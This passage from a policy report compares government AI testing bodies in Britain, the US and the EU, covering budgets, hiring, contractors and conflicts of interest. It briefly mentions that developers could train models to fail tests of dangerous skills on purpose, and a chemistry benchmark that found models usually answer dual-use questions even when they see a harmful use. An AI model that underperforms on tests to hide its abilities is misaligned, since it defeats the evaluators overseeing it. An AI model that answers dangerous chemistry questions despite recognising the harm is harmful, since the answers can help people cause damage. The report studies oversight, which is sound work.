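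UK AISI does some of the work the study proposed for a hub. It worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice about defending against the most advanced models, and it will provide evidence as ministers decide whether to strengthen security rules for autonomous AI. However, its remit is narrower than the regulators' work. A minister wrote in a 2025 letter about renaming the institute, *Letter AI Security Institute*, that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A regulator that wants to know whether a hiring tool discriminates against women would have to get help elsewhere.

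Testing before release can also miss harms that appear when people use a product. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's work had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The minister pointed to rules that apply when people use AI, including new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the law on illegal content. This division of labour is reasonable if the regulator can investigate a chatbot once the law covers it, and to do that it again needs technical staff, either its own or borrowed.

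### CAISSI's budget, directors and publications

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Published figures for its budget differ mainly because of a loan. An Associated Press article carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gave $10 million a year in November, which is what Congress appropriates. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains that its figure of $15 million for the operating budget includes a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years at $5 million a year.

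Comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. UK AISI's $88 million is nearly nine times the $10 million appropriation, and the Associated Press described CAISI's budget as about one-eighth of the British one. The British figure is almost six times the $15 million, which is the ratio given in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The loan period ended with the 2026 fiscal year on 30 September, so $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can count on without new money.

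Despite its small budget, the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But companies and other federal officials do not have to follow its advice.

It also had three leaders in 2026. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. UK AISI changed leaders in 2026 too, but Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, stayed on as vice-chair when she left that full-time role in September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the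 AI Security Institute* (2026).

In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the reported order in a letter that his office included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that publishing helps outside researchers and that the centre had used it to warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. The halt may not have been total, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

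UK AISI shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But an agency can withhold the method and still publish the conclusion. If it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it found a model safe, found it dangerous or never tested it.

### Access before release

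Some important testing decisions went to other agencies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. According to Budd's letter, the three agencies also decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations, under voluntary agreements.

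The order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. A company can hardly treat early access as optional if it thinks officials may block a model they have not seen.

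### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A peer in the Lords debate said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. By 16 June the models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

CAISSI seems to have tested one of the models days before the withdrawal, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and his former AI adviser David Sacks. Transformer cites a Politico report that named seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of whom worked for CAISSI. Fall met Anthropic and administration officials for technical talks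 the following Monday, after the withdrawal.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Transformer relied partly on unnamed sources, and officials who never met CAISSI's engineers could still have read their results. Another peer in the Lords debate understood that the Americans had acted because of security flaws in the model, with no hidden agenda. That could be true even if CAISSI played little part, because UK AISI had also found flaws. Anthropic's published safety report on the two models lists several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI. The British testers may have been more successful, or the American results may simply have gone to officials rather than into company documents.

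The withdrawal shows that a government can stop a model without strong technical staff, or without listening to the staff it has. It is less clear that this makes companies behave better. If political connections determine who is punished, a company with safe models is about as likely to be punished as one with dangerous models, and companies might gain more by hiring a lobbyist than by improving their safeguards. A published finding linking the withdrawal to a particular flaw would have shown Anthropic and its competitors what to fix.

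In Britain, by contrast, the institute had tested both models but had no power to delay them. Burnham's government would need a new law to gain that power. The American government could already use export controls, but it needed a better process for deciding when to use them.

### How much money would be enough?

Nearly everyone who has studied CAISI's budget thinks it is too small, including Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. The proposed increases vary widely because they would pay for different work.

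| Annual amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | appropriation in fiscal 2026 | FedScoop |
| about $15 million | the same, plus half the loan | IFP |
| $20 million | a House bill that would establish the centre in law | FedScoop |
| $26 million | a "limited" centre | IFP |
| $27 million | the administration's request for fiscal 2027 | IFP |
| $67–155 million | an expanded centre with secure computing | FAS |
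| $84 million | an "equipped" centre | IFP |
| about $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate | FedScoop |

The Institute for Progress based its figures on the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. It assumed that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the whole $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for chips. With $26 million, the centre could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, but would have little time to work with intelligence agencies or industry.

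Of the $84 million for an equipped centre, $24.6 million would go on developing tests and standards and $13.7 million on running tests and tracking AI progress. Computing power would account for 8 percent of the budget for staff and overheads, or just under $6 million. That may be too low if UK AISI is right about the cost of informative tests.

The think tank also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if testing took the same share of its government budget as in Britain. That figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because a test costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

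The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* sets out a more ambitious plan, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The money would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff, research on controlling AI, and emergency assessments for the president and the National Security Council. At the Institute for Progress's cost per head, the technical staff would cost about $28–53 million a year, less than half the annual budget.

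One of those is secure computing. Some tests require the model's weights, and an agency that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. The FAS plan therefore includes a computing facility with no outside network connection, built to withstand attacks by hostile states. The facility could need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, according to one estimate the plan cites, but the security would take too long to put in place for Congress to buy it quickly after a crisis.

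Congress is considering much less, in a House bill worth $20 million a year sponsored by Obernolte, a California Republican. He thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. Transformer instead cites a procedural rule that set a ceiling of $20 million.

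With a larger budget, CAISI would have had more engineers in June and perhaps found more flaws in Anthropic's models, but no one in the White House would have been required to read its findings.

### Working close to the White House

The centre's reporting line has since moved closer to the people who made that decision. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

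Supporters of the move can cite a major decision about AI in June, on which experts within the Commerce Department had little effect. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decision-making. Being closer could also bring the centre more money, and Kratsios had already backed more resources in July. The FAS plan would make the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with direct channels for urgent warnings.

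Britain's experience partly supports this argument. In July 2026 the government said that UK AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. Until September Leung also advised the prime minister on AI, and Transformer links the institute's influence partly to such connections. A letter from a little-known standards office might have taken months to reach Burnham.

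Critics of the American move told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The risk comes from giving the White House control over the experts, not from giving the experts access to the president, since an adviser can warn the president and still publish an unwelcome result. CAISSI's staff now work for officials who can affect their careers, in a centre that lost one director after four days and cannot publish freely. Even if nobody changes a result, a company that loses a decision can claim that somebody did, and CAISSI has no published record to rebut the claim.

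The centre also has duties that are in some tension with neutral testing. NIST says the centre's work includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. A foreign government might reasonably wonder whether such a body would announce that an American model was more dangerous than a Chinese one. If the centre published its methods and results, UK AISI or independent researchers could check them and try to repeat the tests.

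UK AISI's position is stronger, but it rests mostly on custom. Burnham asked it to publish its letter, but a prime minister who disliked the next one could keep it private. Parliament's access is uncertain too. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Obernolte's bill would give CAISSI a basis in law, which would make it harder for an administration to abolish. To make its findings more trustworthy, Congress would also have to protect CAISSI's right to publish and limit the White House's power to dismiss its director.

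## Why do agencies struggle to hire AI experts?

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily shut down ChatGPT in the country. It then tried to hire four AI experts but failed because a dozen candidates dropped out over pay and other issues, according to a Reuters report that Fox News carried in 2024. The Garante could stop a product without these experts, much as the American government did with Anthropic's models. It needed them more afterwards, to judge whether a company's changes had solved the problem.

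The Garante attracted some interest but then lost it, with three people withdrawing for every post. The AI Office and the US government have also struggled to turn applicants into staff, and pay is only one reason.

### Pay

Job adverts for the EU AI Office in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Technical staff at top AI companies could easily get packages worth $1 million or more, at least eight times the highest advertised salary. The gap is smaller for most candidates, because EU staff pay little tax and few engineers have an offer from a top company. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said the Office's salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector.

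Other public bodies have offered more. The table adds figures for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI*, 2024) and for the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme (Global Government Forum, *US government launches Tech Force to bring in digital talent*).

| Date | Job | Annual pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
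| 2024 | posts at EU agencies, including the AI Office | about $65,000 | Fox News |
| 2024 | AI specialist, US Department of Homeland Security | $143,000 | Fox News |
| 2024 | most senior posts at UK AISI | up to about $171,000 | Fox News |
| November 2024 | AI Office lead scientific adviser | about €162,000–180,000 basic | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| 2025 | AI Office postings | $55,000–120,000 | Transformer |
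| 2025 | technical staff at top AI companies | $1 million or more | Transformer |
| December 2025 | US Tech Force | $150,000–200,000 | Global Government Forum |

The posts the Commission hopes to fill in 2027 are unlikely to close the gap. The technology specialists will be contract staff in the Function Group IV grade. An advert for a different Commission job in that grade, reproduced by EU Bubble Jobs, listed a basic salary of €4,449 to €6,445 a month from July 2025, or about €53,000 to €77,000 a year.

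Even the best public salaries in the table are far below what the top companies pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that experts in testing models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. But UK AISI also pays much less than the companies, and it has hired from both Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Reuters that such people want more than a high salary. He has an interest in presenting the institute that way, but it did make those hires, so low pay cannot fully explain why other agencies fail to recruit experts.

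### Two empty posts in Brussels

The AI Office's lead scientific adviser was to guide its testing of general-purpose models. The job paid well by public-sector standards and attracted dozens of applications, yet it stayed empty for more than a year. The Commission first looked for someone inside the EU institutions. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* called it highly unlikely that the institutions already employed such a scientist. Bertuzzi's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* (October 2024) reported that the Commission had found nobody suitable and had decided to let outsiders apply.

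Outside applicants had until 13 December 2024 to apply to be lead scientific adviser at the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A year later the Office still had no adviser. It eventually chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford researcher who studies how to verify that systems with random behaviour do what they should, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His appointment was public by the time the Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

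The European Commission's AI Office took about 18 months to find a head for its safety unit. In June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, would get the job, but he did not. The post was still empty in August 2025, when the rules on general-purpose models began to apply. It went in December 2025 to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

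The European Commission's AI Office hires slowly. Recruitment for ordinary posts takes several months, and Transformer reports that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. In the latest round, candidates for the 2027 posts had to express interest by 8 September 2026, so some could wait more than a year for an offer. According to the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), they may also have to sit a multiple-choice test, and the first contract lasts one year. A good engineer with a permanent job has little reason to wait for such a contract, especially since the Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget changes.

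**Nationality and experience.** Applicants for the 2027 posts must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. The adviser's post had the same conditions, plus 15 years' professional experience, which ruled out anyone who had started work after 2009. Many researchers who specialise in today's models are too young to qualify. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small. The Commission also faces political pressure to balance its staff among 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, doubts that any written rule requires this.

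The citizenship rule is somewhat flexible. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist and said that EU rules allowed non-EU staff under certain conditions. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reports that she withdrew after criticism from politicians including the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The obstacle is therefore partly political, and changing the rules would not remove it. UK AISI, by contrast, says it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

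**Location.** The 2027 posts are in Brussels. Pal said that sought-after European experts often move to the United States for higher pay or choose European centres of AI work such as London, Paris and Amsterdam. It is hard to tell how much Brussels itself puts people off, because someone who prefers London may also be choosing a higher salary or more interesting colleagues.

### Clearances and procedures in Washington

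The default hiring process for most US government jobs takes about 100 days. A security clearance takes another two to six months or more, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. If the two happen in sequence, a new employee could wait five to nine months to start. Much of the delay reflects priorities, since political appointees sometimes get clearances in days or weeks. Agencies can also grant an interim clearance, which lets someone start before the final decision, but they do so unevenly.

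Hiring delays are most serious in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that the government has too few AI security specialists and cannot bring in outsiders as quickly as a crisis would require.

Agencies do not always use the faster hiring routes they have. In 2023 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, let agencies skip the usual ranking of candidates for several kinds of AI job. By April 2024 only about 30 percent of relevant job adverts used this power, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). One reason may be a shortage of people who know how to recruit engineers. Agencies typically have no human resources staff with time to focus on technical hiring, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation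 in Federal Agencies* (2026).

### The American surge and the cuts

President Biden ordered an AI "talent surge" in October 2023. Two fellowship programmes then received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in two weeks. They planned to hire 114 technologists in 2024, fewer than one for every 20 applications. Across government, agencies and fellowship programmes hired at least 172 people by the end of March 2024. Agencies planned to hire over 500 more by late 2025 and said they would still be at least 350 people short.

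These totals overstate the gain in technical skill. The task force counted not only AI specialists but also "AI-enabling" staff, including lawyers, programme managers and recruiters. Many of the people hired also worked on using AI to improve public services, for example by cutting waiting times for Social Security, rather than on checking companies' models.

The surge had brought in more than 200 AI experts by the time President Trump took office in January 2025. Former federal officials told Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that the new administration quickly pushed most of them out. They were part of a much larger cut to the federal workforce. By March 2026, the government had fired, laid off or bought out more than 387,000 employees since the inauguration and hired about 123,000, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

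In December 2025 the administration launched the Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for two-year terms. By late May 2026 agencies had hired about 200, but only about ten had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). By mid-November about 500 were working, half the target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The government had lost more than 16,500 IT workers since Trump took office, so the Tech Force had replaced about 3 percent of them.

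One cause of the delay was the legal preference for veterans. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote in an August post that the preference had made hiring difficult for the Tech Force. His agency temporarily put him on leave because of it.

The evidence that the cuts frightened off new applicants is weak. OPM had more than 700 Tech Force candidates to offer agencies by April 2026. Most were young, though, and a two-year job carries less risk for them than for a senior researcher who would have to leave a well-paid position. CAISI's loss of a director after four days may have been a stronger warning to people at that level.

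### Do experts dislike the work?

Some of the work is probably unattractive to AI experts. The Tech Force concentrates on updating old government systems, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests that adding model testing to the Tech Force's projects could attract better candidates. Outside government, engineers can rarely test the most advanced models for national security risks. The AI Office's jobs combine evaluations with infringement cases and meetings with member states, a mix that may appeal to fewer researchers.

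At least two of the Office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. They may have wanted to spend more time on research, but UK AISI is also in London and probably paid better. No survey of people who turned down such jobs separates these motives, so the desire for research time is the least certain of the causes.

### Which remedies bring in skill?

UK AISI is the best evidence that an agency can hire experts if it changes the rules. The government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, let it pay above normal civil service rates and opened many jobs to foreigners. It quickly hired experts, including Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind. Its testers have since broken the safeguards of leading models, which a large but unskilled staff could not have done. Because Britain made all these changes at once, the effect of higher pay alone is unknown. The institute also doesn't enforce any law, so its experts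 have more time for research than a regulator's staff would.

The evidence on special pay by itself is mostly about headcount. The Department of Homeland Security used fast-track hiring to recruit for a corps of 50 AI technologists, and its advertised salary was close to private pay for IT specialists. This shows that an agency could make a competitive offer to people with ordinary AI skills. The Tech Force pays slightly more, and the chief information officer of the US housing department called its candidates impressive. But he said this in May 2026, when his department was only starting background checks on the people it had chosen.

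Fellowships attract young people who might not otherwise consider a government career, but they do not guarantee a job. In the ten years before the Presidential Management Fellows programme closed in 2025, about half of its finalists never got a federal post. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which seems to have discouraged hiring.

Short terms also reduce the amount of useful work an agency gets from its experts. Suppose a new tester needs six months to become useful, and each departure leaves the post empty for five months. If testers stay for two years, the agency gets 18 useful months out of every 29, or 62 percent. If they stay for four years, it gets 42 out of 53, or 79 percent. The US Digital Corps avoids part of this loss because its two-year fellowship was designed to lead to a permanent federal job. Robles (2026) reports in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates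 largest class of fellows yet* that the program graduated its largest class in July 2026. A House bill described in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) would make it easier for other fellows to stay.

Governments could also charge AI companies for supervision, as the Commission already does with the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. If the AI Office wanted 50 more people at €150,000 each, ten companies could cover the cost by paying €750,000 each, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. However, the money would fund more posts at the same salaries unless the EU also changed its pay scales, and it wouldn't change the nationality rules.

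The FDA has collected fees from drug companies since 1992 and used them to hire more reviewers. Reviews became faster, which is good evidence that the agency gained capacity, but not that its judgment improved. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after talks between the agency and the industry, so companies regularly get a chance to ask for something in return. An AI agency would be safer with a levy fixed permanently by law.

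### Moving between agencies and companies

Former company staff know how developers build models and where a test report might mislead. The AI Office's safety unit, for example, has hired Simon Möller from Google. Hübert and colleagues' model suggests that such hires can make a government less dependent on the industry, at least if they do technical work rather than set policy.

That distinction helps in judging a dispute from June 2026, when the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, its AI envoy. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reports that the appointment came weeks after Siemens helped weaken the AI Act, and that critics said it gave industry lobbyists influence over policy. The objection is stronger for Snabe than it would be for someone like Möller, because an envoy is closer to policy than an engineer who runs tests.

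Secondments create a more direct conflict, because the person expects to return to their employer. The Tech Force borrows managers from technology companies, and its partners include OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft. The managers take unpaid leave and keep shares they have earned but not yet received. The Justice Department's lawyers approved this arrangement. About 15 managers were in the pipeline in May 2026, and there is no public evidence yet of what they have contributed.

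Suppose one of these managers has $2 million in such shares and joins a team that tests the company's new model. A bad result that cut the share price by 5 percent would cost the manager $100,000, at least half a year's pay on the Tech Force scale. Federal rules forbid employees to take official action that could unduly benefit them financially, and ethics offices may have to judge each case separately. An agency could keep the manager away from tests of that company's models, but it would lose the manager's help on the models they know best.

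The chance of a later job in industry can also influence officials while they are still in government. Tech Force partners have agreed to consider its alumni for jobs, and OPM presents this as a benefit of the scheme. A tester who hopes to work for a developer next year might hesitate to write a harsh report about it. But fewer young engineers might join without the prospect of a good job afterwards.

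Existing cooling-off rules deal with only part of this. EU staff must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or set conditions if the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests. Senior EU officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues for a year after leaving. American law permanently bars former employees from representing a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, and it limits senior staff's contacts with their old agency for one year.

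The American rules still let a tester join a developer the day after leaving the agency and explain how the agency designs its tests. A longer ban on such moves would protect the agency better, but AI skills go out of date quickly, and few engineers would accept two years of government pay followed by a year out of the field. Agencies could pay people during a shorter ban, or change their test questions whenever a tester leaves.

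### A few experts and many generalists

Agencies may not need to hire many AI experts. A regulator could hire a few senior ones and train lawyers, auditors and economists to do the rest of the work. Companies already run most of the tests, and trained generalists can check the paperwork and follow up missed deadlines. The Commission is partly taking this approach. Its 2027 recruitment covers legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals as well as technologists. It can also consult its Scientific Panel.

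The Centre for Future Generations disagrees, arguing that the Office needs scientific experience at every level, from its advisers to its policy officers. A simple calculation supports that view for testing. Suppose an agency has three senior experts who each work 200 days a year and spend half that time on meetings, hiring and training, leaving 300 days between them. If companies release 30 major models a year, the experts have ten days per model, enough to read a report closely and question the company about it. But if a single evaluation takes 100 person-days, they could complete only three a year, even if they read no reports.

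Generalists can't easily fill that gap, because they may not recognize which problems to pass to a senior expert. For example, a trained lawyer who sees nothing odd in a low score won't report it.

Relying on a few experts is also risky, because if one of three leaves, the agency loses a third of its senior skill. Judging by the AI Office's search for an adviser, a replacement could take more than a year to find. A few experts could be enough for a national authority that mostly checks documents and can borrow a testing team, but an agency that has to test advanced models itself also needs engineers working under its senior experts.

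## Can an agency buy the expertise it lacks?

An agency that can't recruit enough specialists can hire a firm that already employs them. The EU's AI Office has done this for some of its most technical work, including tests of general-purpose models. Contractors can supply skills the Office would struggle to keep on its own staff. But officials still have to tell good work from bad, and some contractors also work for the companies the Office oversees.

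### The AI Office's safety contracts

In 2025 the AI Office sought outside help through a European Commission call for tenders, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The Commission divided the work into six contracts, called lots. Before the call opened, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put its value at €9.08 million. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, broke down that figure. In July a Romanian procurement listing, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), estimated the value at €9.33 million.

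| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| 4 | harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | sociotechnical risks, roughly the harms that arise from how society uses a model | about €2.3 million together with lot 6 |
| 6 | software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents | see lot 5 |

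The first five contracts follow much the same steps. The contractor holds workshops with the AI Office and produces a risk model, which sets out how an AI model could lead to harm and how likely each step is. The risk model leads to scenarios and thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes serious enough to act on. The contractor then builds new tests, fits existing public tests into the same framework, and writes a standard procedure and reporting template. The Office can also order more complex work, such as red-teaming or an uplift study, which measures how much more people can do with a model than without it. Regular briefings cover new models, incidents and techniques for eliciting models' capabilities.

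The new tests will be private to the Commission. This matters because public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. A developer that knew the questions on a test of dangerous skills could also train its model to get them wrong.

The winners of at least two lots are public. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the work on lot 1 for three years. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three more organisations are subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming on manipulation as a subcontractor on lot 4. The Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks. It had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, so it knows the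 rules that its tests will help enforce.

The contracts buy less labour than one might expect from the headline figure. If lot 1 costs €1.8 million over three years, it provides €600,000 a year, enough for four full-time specialists at €150,000 each, shared among six organisations. If all six contracts ran for three years and cost €9.33 million, they would pay for about 21 people, compared with about 40 staff in the safety unit. The number would be lower once the contractors had paid for computing and human trials. The main benefit is access to rare skills, because the Office can use part of a biosecurity specialist's time without finding one who wants a Commission job.

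### What the contractors can decide

Under the AI Act, contractors can help the Commission monitor compliance and evaluate models, but only the Commission can demand that a company reduce a risk or restrict a model. On paper, officials judge the evidence that contractors supply.

The risk models make that division less clear. Suppose 200 criminal groups attempt a certain cyberattack each year, 5 percent of them succeed, and each success costs the victims €10 million. The expected damage is €100 million a year. If a new AI model doubles the success rate, the damage rises by €100 million. But if the model also enables 200 more groups to try, the total becomes

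400 × 0.10 × €10 million = €400 million,

an increase of €300 million. If the threshold is an increase of €150 million, the AI model passes under the first assumption and fails under the second. A contractor who leaves out the new groups has more or less decided the case, and an official who only sees the final figure has no way of knowing.

The Commission could reduce this problem by asking a second team to build its own risk model, but there are few such teams, and governments share them. SecureBio (2026) describes its EU work as its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after one from the American testing centre. That experience is valuable, and it may keep the two governments from paying for the same mistakes twice. But if Brussels and Washington both conclude that a model is safe, their agreement is weaker evidence if their tests came from the same people.

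AI companies also use these specialists. OpenAI's 2025 safety report on ChatGPT agent, for instance, included tests by SecureBio. The Commission has to take such work into account when it appoints evaluators, but a strict ban on anyone who has done it would exclude many of the people who know how to run the tests. It makes more sense to bar contractors from evaluating their clients' models and have someone else check the thresholds.

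### The dispute over the Code of Practice

An earlier contract for less technical work caused more controversy. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that external consultants would manage the drafting of the Code for general-purpose models. The Commission gave the work to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, under an existing framework contract. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text itself.

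*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, found that all three organisations had ties to companies the Code would cover. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, while Wavestone was working for the AI Office. Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay CEPS €15,000 to €30,000 a year and get a say in its research priorities.

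According to the investigators' sources, the consultants organised meetings, collected questions, handled communications, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. That last task gave them some influence, because a drafter with hundreds of comments may read most of them only in summary. A consultant could play down an objection by describing it as a minor point of wording. The investigation did not show that any consultant did this.

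In May 2025, the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both firms, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The tender specifications barred bidders with conflicting interests that could harm their performance.

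Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest policy for the European Parliament, was more cautious. He told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion and that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

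The Commission did not answer those questions before the investigation came out, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to a related complaint, that AI companies had better access to the drafters than other participants. He said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His response did not address whether the consultants were independent.

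The complaint does not appear to have led to a public finding. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* highlights a different AI inquiry, into how the Commission oversees the writing of technical standards. In 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three ongoing AI inquiries, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None was about the consultants, though one concerned possible gaps between the AI Act and a related Code of Practice.

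An older case suggests why a complaint like this is hard to win. In 2020 the Commission hired BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how banking rules should treat environmental and social risks. Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, said a company's bid for a study that would inform rules on its own business deserved much more critical scrutiny. But she mainly blamed public procurement law, whose definition of a conflict of interest she found too vague for such a case, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been more vigilant in the BlackRock case*. After later inquiries by the Ombudsman, including one into the hiring of a consultancy to study merger decisions, the Commission updated its internal guidance on professional conflicts of interest.

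BlackRock's conflict was more serious than Wavestone's, because BlackRock advised on the substance of the policy. By the same reasoning, the AI Office should check the specialists who set danger thresholds more closely than those who organise meetings. The Commission already has a model for this in its checks on the outside experts who assess defence projects. It asks them about their investments and their relatives' links to the industry, and has improved its software to search for conflicts they did not mention.

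### A chemistry test from Scale AI

The American testing centre, CAISSI, has received outside help through a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI models. They announced the partnership in February 2025, and Scale published the first test, DualChem, 20 months later. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose to start with chemistry, and Scale's research lead worked on the test with the centre.

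DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad ends, such as how to make a certain kind of molecule. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered the question anyway.

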